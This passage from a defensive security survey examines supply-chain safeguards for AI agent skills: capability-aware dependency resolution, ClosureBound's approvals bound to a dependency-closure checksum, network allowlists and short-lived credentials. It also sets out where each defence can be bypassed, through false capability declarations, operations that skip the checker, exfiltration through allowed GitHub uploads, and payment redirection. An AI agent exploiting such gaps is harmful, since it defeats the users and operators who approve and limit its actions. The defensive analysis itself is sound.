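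An ordinary package manager chooses versions that are compatible with one another, without considering what they can do. Bhardwaj adds capabilities to this choice in the Agent Dependency Graph, which records the available versions of each skill, their dependencies and conflicts, and the capabilities that each version requires. The resolver turns these into a logic problem with one true-or-false variable for each version, where "true" means that the version is installed. Its new rule is:

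if Cap(s, v) ⊈ A, then x(s, v) = false

The rule excludes any version of a skill that requires a capability the operator's policy doesn't allow. Cap(s, v) is the set of capabilities that version v of skill s requires, A is the set that the policy allows, and x(s, v) is the variable for that version.

Suppose a skill called lecture-notes depends on slide-maker, and the policy allows access to files but not the network. If version 2.0 of slide-maker needs the network and version 1.4 doesn't, the resolver installs 1.4. If lecture-notes requires version 2.0, the resolver installs neither skill. If resolution succeeds, the resolver produces a lockfile with a checksum for each skill. On artificial graphs of 1,000 skills, resolution took a median of 27 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

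Bhardwaj proves that the resolver finds an installation that satisfies all the rules exactly when one exists. But the proof takes the recorded dependencies and capabilities as given. If slide-maker 2.0 falsely declares that it doesn't use the network, and nothing corrects the record, the resolver will accept the declaration and the proof will still hold. The graph also has to include which skills depend on which, and few skills have a metadata field for listing their dependencies.

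Bhardwaj's separate check of a skill's contents can catch some false declarations. The proof for this check covers only the operations the check extracts. It doesn't cover commands that a script assembles while running, or harmful behavior that arises from how a model interprets the instructions. The runtime sandbox that would enforce the declared capabilities is so far only a design.

The resolver also checks each skill separately, so it doesn't prevent dangerous combinations, such as one skill that reads private files and another that uses the network.

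### Tying approval to a resolved closure

A user's approval of a skill usually stays valid when the skill's dependencies change. ClosureBound, which Zhu and Wang presented in September 2026, ties the approval to an exact dependency closure. It resolves the files, packages, other skills, tools, models and services that a skill uses, then calculates a checksum for the whole dependency graph. The approval contains this checksum and a limit on what the skill may do, such as one payment of up to $500 to a named supplier.

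Just before the payment takes effect, ClosureBound resolves the closure again and compares the checksums. It also translates the request into a standard description that includes the recipient and the amount, so the same limit applies whether the payment is made through a browser, a shell or a payment tool.

In the earlier invoice-pay example, the new version of bank-wire would change the checksum, so ClosureBound would block the payment until someone approved the new closure. If the approved version of bank-wire tried to change the recipient, the checksum would still match, but the payment would break the limit.

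Zhu and Wang tested ClosureBound on 40 artificial cases, 32 of them unsafe, and it decided all 40 correctly. A version that checked the closure only when the skill loaded allowed 20 of the unsafe cases, and a version that checked only the effect allowed 16. The researchers wrote both the program and the cases, and designed the cases to expose these omissions, so the results show why ClosureBound needs each check but don't predict its success rate in real use.

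They also explored all 84,608 states of a simplified model and found no violation of the safety rules. A full check took a median of 0.12 milliseconds, excluding contacting registries and verifying signatures, which would probably take much longer. The prototype used artificial records and was not connected to real package managers or MCP servers.

The proofs assume that ClosureBound finds every relevant dependency and that every protected operation passes through it. The LiteLLM malware would have violated the second assumption, because it ran when Python started and sent the stolen keys out itself. ClosureBound also can't detect malicious behavior that was already in the approved closure. Nor can it detect a change on a remote server that keeps the same address and description, unless it has evidence of which version the server runs.

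Frequent updates would make ClosureBound tiring to use, since each change to the closure needs a new approval. The JavaScript server in the earlier estimates receives 66 dependency updates a year, and installations by agents could add many more. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that the security firm Bloom found agents installing almost 350 packages a month on some developers' machines, or about 12 a day. Few people would examine each one carefully. Zhu and Wang suggest using a policy to approve some version ranges in advance, which reduces the work but also accepts releases that nobody has seen.

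When ClosureBound can't predict what a shell command will do, it can fall back on a broad limit, such as one folder and a few internet domains. An operator can also set such a limit directly on the whole process.

### Boundaries around the whole process

A boundary around a process limits what the environment permits (E in the earlier formula), so it applies to every package in the process, including those missing from the inventory.

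A network allowlist would have disrupted several of the attacks. It would have kept the LiteLLM malware from sending out stolen keys and blocked the download in the Paperclip setup guide. It would also have stopped the axios script from downloading its remote-access program, as long as the allowlist was active during installation.

The Nx malware is harder to stop with an allowlist because it uploaded stolen data to the victims' own GitHub accounts. Coding agents often need GitHub, so many allowlists would have permitted the upload. An allowlist that includes npm also lets an agent fetch any package there, including malicious ones. Mozilla.ai recommends a private registry that serves only vetted versions. This removes most of that risk, but someone has to vet the packages, and the registry software may have flaws, as in OpenAI's tests.

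Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use them. Trusted publishing, for example, replaces a permanent key for uploading packages with a temporary one that the registry issues to a specific automated process. It might have prevented the LiteLLM attack, which relied on a leaked publishing key. In the axios attack, however, the attacker bypassed the project's automated process. Trusted publishing helps in such cases only if the project also forbids other ways of publishing.

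The system that issues temporary credentials can also have flaws. Bloom found that npm's trusted publishing identified GitHub repositories by name instead of by permanent ID. According to Adebayo, this left more than 1,500 packages open to attacks that required no stolen credentials, until GitHub fixed the flaw in October 2026. Temporary credentials also don't help much if malicious code can request new ones, as the agent-framework malware did from Azure.

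Keeping keys in a separate program protects them from an agent's packages, but that program has dependencies too. Mozilla.ai points out that a gateway such as LiteLLM holds the keys for every model provider a company uses. Moving keys to a gateway therefore makes the gateway's packages more attractive to attackers.

Running an MCP server remotely keeps a poisoned package away from the user's files, but the package can still reach the data the agent sends and the credentials the server holds. The user also gives up control over updates, so a lockfile or waiting period on the user's machine doesn't affect the server's packages.

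In the invoice-pay example, the new version of bank-wire could still send the money to the wrong recipient even if it contacted only the approved bank and used only a short-lived credential. A network allowlist can't prevent this, because the connection is legitimate. The bank could prevent it by issuing a credential valid only for payments to suppliers the user had already approved.
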